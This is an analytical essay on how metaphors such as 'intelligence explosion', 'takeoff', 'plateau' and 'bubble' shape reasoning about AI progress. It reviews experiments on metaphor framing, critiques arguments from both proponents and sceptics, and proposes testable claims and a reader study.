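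Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. Researchers had all counted these programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the programmes' average rating fell from 59 in 2011 to 37 in a new sample in 2014. After reclassifying the programmes as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect in data from the 1,026-person experiment.

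Reclassifying an answer after a disappointing result is risky, because researchers can often find a classification that gives the result they want. Here the researchers had ratings to justify the change, though the earlier ratings came from only 35 people. Their new experiment is more persuasive. In it, 521 people chose between street patrols and educational reform, so there was nothing to reclassify, and the researchers found the effect again.

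*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) provides weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Christmann and Göhring tested 115 students and reported a successful replication, with a *p*-value of 0.034. That figure comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also left out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the result was no longer significant.

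The crime experiments suggest that a metaphor can sometimes shift opinion a little. Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the effect size in their earlier five-option experiments at 0.15 and 0.17, on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. The effect also depends on details such as the list of answers. None of these experiments used "explosion" or "takeoff", and a reader with settled views on AI might respond less to a metaphor than someone reading about Addison, a city they had never heard of.

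### Growth that people underestimate

People also misjudge growth when there is no metaphor. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked participants to extend exponential series of numbers and graphs by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers.

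Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months. After three years it reaches 512. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months and expects it to keep gaining 1 every four months will predict 10.

A dramatic word might correct this mistake. If "explosion" raised that person's guess from 10 to 100, the guess would be much better. But the word doesn't specify a number, so it could just as easily raise the guess to 10,000. If the growth were linear, it would turn a good guess into a bad one. A writer who says "about 500 times higher in three years" corrects the underestimate without that risk.

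### How the public pictures AI

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including tools, brains, thieves and gods.

The researchers scored how human-like each metaphor made AI by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" scores higher than "AI is a library". Over the period, the average human-likeness score rose by 34 per cent, and a similar score for warmth by 41 per cent. The metaphors and the scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but the survey can't show whether the metaphor caused the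 distrust or resulted from it.

The question was about how AI works, so the answers are weak evidence of how people think it will grow. Someone can think of AI as a library and still expect the library to double in size every year. Cheng and colleagues' method would be well suited to studying expectations of growth if researchers asked people what AI progress is like and then had them make a forecast.

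### Who acts in the sentence

Growth metaphors can also affect an argument by leaving people out of it. When Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", he made the takeoff the subject of the verb and didn't say who had started it. A plainer sentence would be "OpenAI and its competitors have begun to use AI to speed up their research, and we intend to continue." Altman might not accept that version, but it makes the reader wonder whether the companies ought to continue. His own sentence doesn't raise that question, although he runs one of the companies that would have to answer it. The plainer sentence also uses "we" to mean OpenAI, which can choose whether to continue, while in Altman's "We are past the event horizon" the word seems to mean humanity, carried along together.

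Metaphors for the effects of AI can also hide the decisions that cause them. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, found writers who feared an AI "tsunami" crashing into the labour market and others who wanted to "ride" it. When AI replaces a job, an employer has decided to replace it, and a government could tax or restrict that decision. The tsunami metaphor can draw attention away from these choices, because nobody decides to send a tsunami and people can only protect themselves, leave or try to benefit from it.

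A "race" is different because it has runners, so the metaphor reminds readers that people are making decisions. It also affects what those people's options seem to be. A runner who stops loses, and the metaphor doesn't suggest that all the runners could agree to slow down. Vinge's argument about competition gives a reason to think such an agreement would fail, but anyone who relies on that argument needs to state it, because companies and governments sometimes keep agreements with their rivals.

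Metaphors from the same source can have different implications. Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026), in *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, compared water metaphors for immigration. "Flood" suggests something that people must stop, whereas "tide" and "wave" are more neutral. American conservatives and liberals drew on the same sources, but conservatives favoured words that emphasized a lack of control. The study examined writers' word choices and did not test readers. The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion". All three involve burning, but "combustion" can describe a process that is both powerful and under control, as in a car engine.

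A metaphor can stand in for several steps of reasoning. In "AI progress will explode, so regulators will have no time to react", the word "explode" replaces four claims: that each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going, that each round of improvement is short, that computing power doesn't run out, and that regulators can't act in the time available. A reader who doubts only the claim about computing power may not notice where to object.

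Sceptics can skip steps in the same way. The argument "AI has hit a wall, so we need no new laws" holds only if today's systems are harmless. If they are already dangerous, new laws may be needed even if AI has stopped improving.

### Plateaus, walls and bubbles

Sceptical metaphors deserve the same scrutiny as the ones they are used to oppose. The table pairs each of four sceptical metaphors with a claim that would make it testable. The numbers are only examples.

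| Word | What it suggests | A claim that evidence could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress levels off after a climb | Epoch's index rises by less than 3 points in 2027 |
| Wall | Progress stops suddenly, however hard people push | The next tenfold increase in training compute brings no gain on tasks chosen beforehand |
| Fizzle | A reaction starts but dies out | AI does most AI research by 2030, and each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last |
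| Bubble | Prices rise far above real value and then collapse | The leading AI companies lose half their combined market value within a year |

The words "plateau", "wall" and "bubble" imply different things. A plateau suggests that progress may resume, since climbers often find another slope at the far side, but a wall doesn't. A bubble concerns the price of investments rather than capability. Investors in the British railway boom of the 1840s lost a great deal of money, but the trains kept running. A collapse in the value of AI companies could slow progress by leaving less money for computers, but a sceptic has to make that connection explicit.

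*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses two of these metaphors when it calls the case for existential risk "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". The word "speculative" changes meaning within the phrase. A speculative hypothesis is one without much evidence, whereas a speculative bubble comes from people who buy in order to sell at a higher price. The existence of a bubble is therefore not evidence about how well supported the hypothesis is.

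The paper also states that every experiment designed to produce self-improving AI gave "modest gains over one or two cycles followed by rapid plateauing and convergence". The metaphor "plateauing" has a testable meaning here, because one system that kept improving itself over many cycles would refute the claim.

El Louadi's two charts are less convincing. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of an explosion. But El Louadi calculated that line from the growth of training compute, using a known relation between computing power and prediction error, rather than plotting test results. The line therefore could not have shown whether AI had begun to speed up its own development in some way other than through more compute.

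The other chart shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending grew severalfold. But no model can score more than 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink near the top. Going from 80 to 90 per cent halves a model's errors, and so does going from 90 to 95, although the second gain is only half as many points. The smaller gains may reflect diminishing returns or a test that had become too easy.

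El Louadi wrote in November 2025. Eleven months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, which is hard to describe as a plateau. Sceptics can still say, without using a metaphor, that nobody has shown the process to be self-amplifying.

### The charge of faith

Some critics object less to the forecast than to the way people believe it. In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. Both concern events that are important, unseen and distant in time. They said that neither rational argument nor observation supported belief in the singularity, so believers were fideists, people who rely on faith. They did not conclude that the singularity would never happen.

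The word "singularity" may appeal to people who hope for salvation or fear an apocalypse, but people can believe true things for bad reasons, so this appeal does not help anyone estimate how quickly AI will improve. Similarly, El Louadi argues that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from the power of a few large companies, but the forecast could be correct even if talking about it is a distraction.

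Defenders of an intelligence explosion also have more evidence than they had in 2012. Eth and Davidson's estimates of *r* and METR's measurements at Anthropic are uncertain, but they could have counted against an explosion. A believer who would change her forecast in response to such figures is not relying on faith, but anyone who would keep predicting an explosion, or a plateau, whatever the results were may well be.

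### Whether to keep the words

Growth metaphors can make readers feel they understand more than they do, which is one reason to drop them. Nerlich recalls describing a philosophy book as "pop-tart philosophy" to a German friend who had never seen a pop-tart. The friend knew he hadn't understood, but someone who knows event horizons only from films may feel well informed after reading Altman's sentence.

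The words can also lead people to favour the wrong policies. Nerlich quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who objects to comparing AI models with nuclear weapons. Biderman thinks rules modelled on nuclear ones would fail to stop people building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition. The term "intelligence explosion" makes it easy to start comparing AI with a bomb, even when the writer has defined the term and isn't making that comparison.

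The plainer phrase "AI-driven acceleration" is about as short as "intelligence explosion" and identifies AI as the cause of the speed. But writers have used the older term for more than sixty years, and a student who searched only for the new phrase would miss Good's paper and most of the objections to it. The new phrase is also partly metaphorical, since "driven" comes from driving animals or vehicles. And the crime experiments give little reason to think that one defined term in a long technical paper will mislead many of its readers.

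"Intelligence explosion" is worth keeping where the writer defines it, as GovAI does, and so is "takeoff" where the writer gives a start and an end. "Runaway" can mean "self-feeding" or "out of control", so it is easier to replace with whichever the writer means. "Singularity" is useful for equations that reach infinity. Writers could drop "event horizon" as a description of the present and say that people can no longer stop AI, if that is what they mean.

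Growth metaphors are hardest to handle in headlines, which have no room for a definition. Headlines also come first, and the experiments on Addison suggest that a metaphor has the most influence at the start of a text. A headline writer who needs a short phrase could use "speeds up".

In longer texts, it may help to give the definition and the numbers before the metaphor. The evidence for this is weak, and comes mainly from the experiment in which a metaphor in the last sentence had no detectable effect on 172 people. Researchers could easily test it directly by giving readers the same figures on AI progress under the heading "intelligence explosion", with or without a definition, or under "AI-driven acceleration". They would then ask readers how fast AI will improve and, separately, how likely governments would be to succeed if they tried to halt the process.

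If about half of readers thought governments could succeed, an experimenter would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups.
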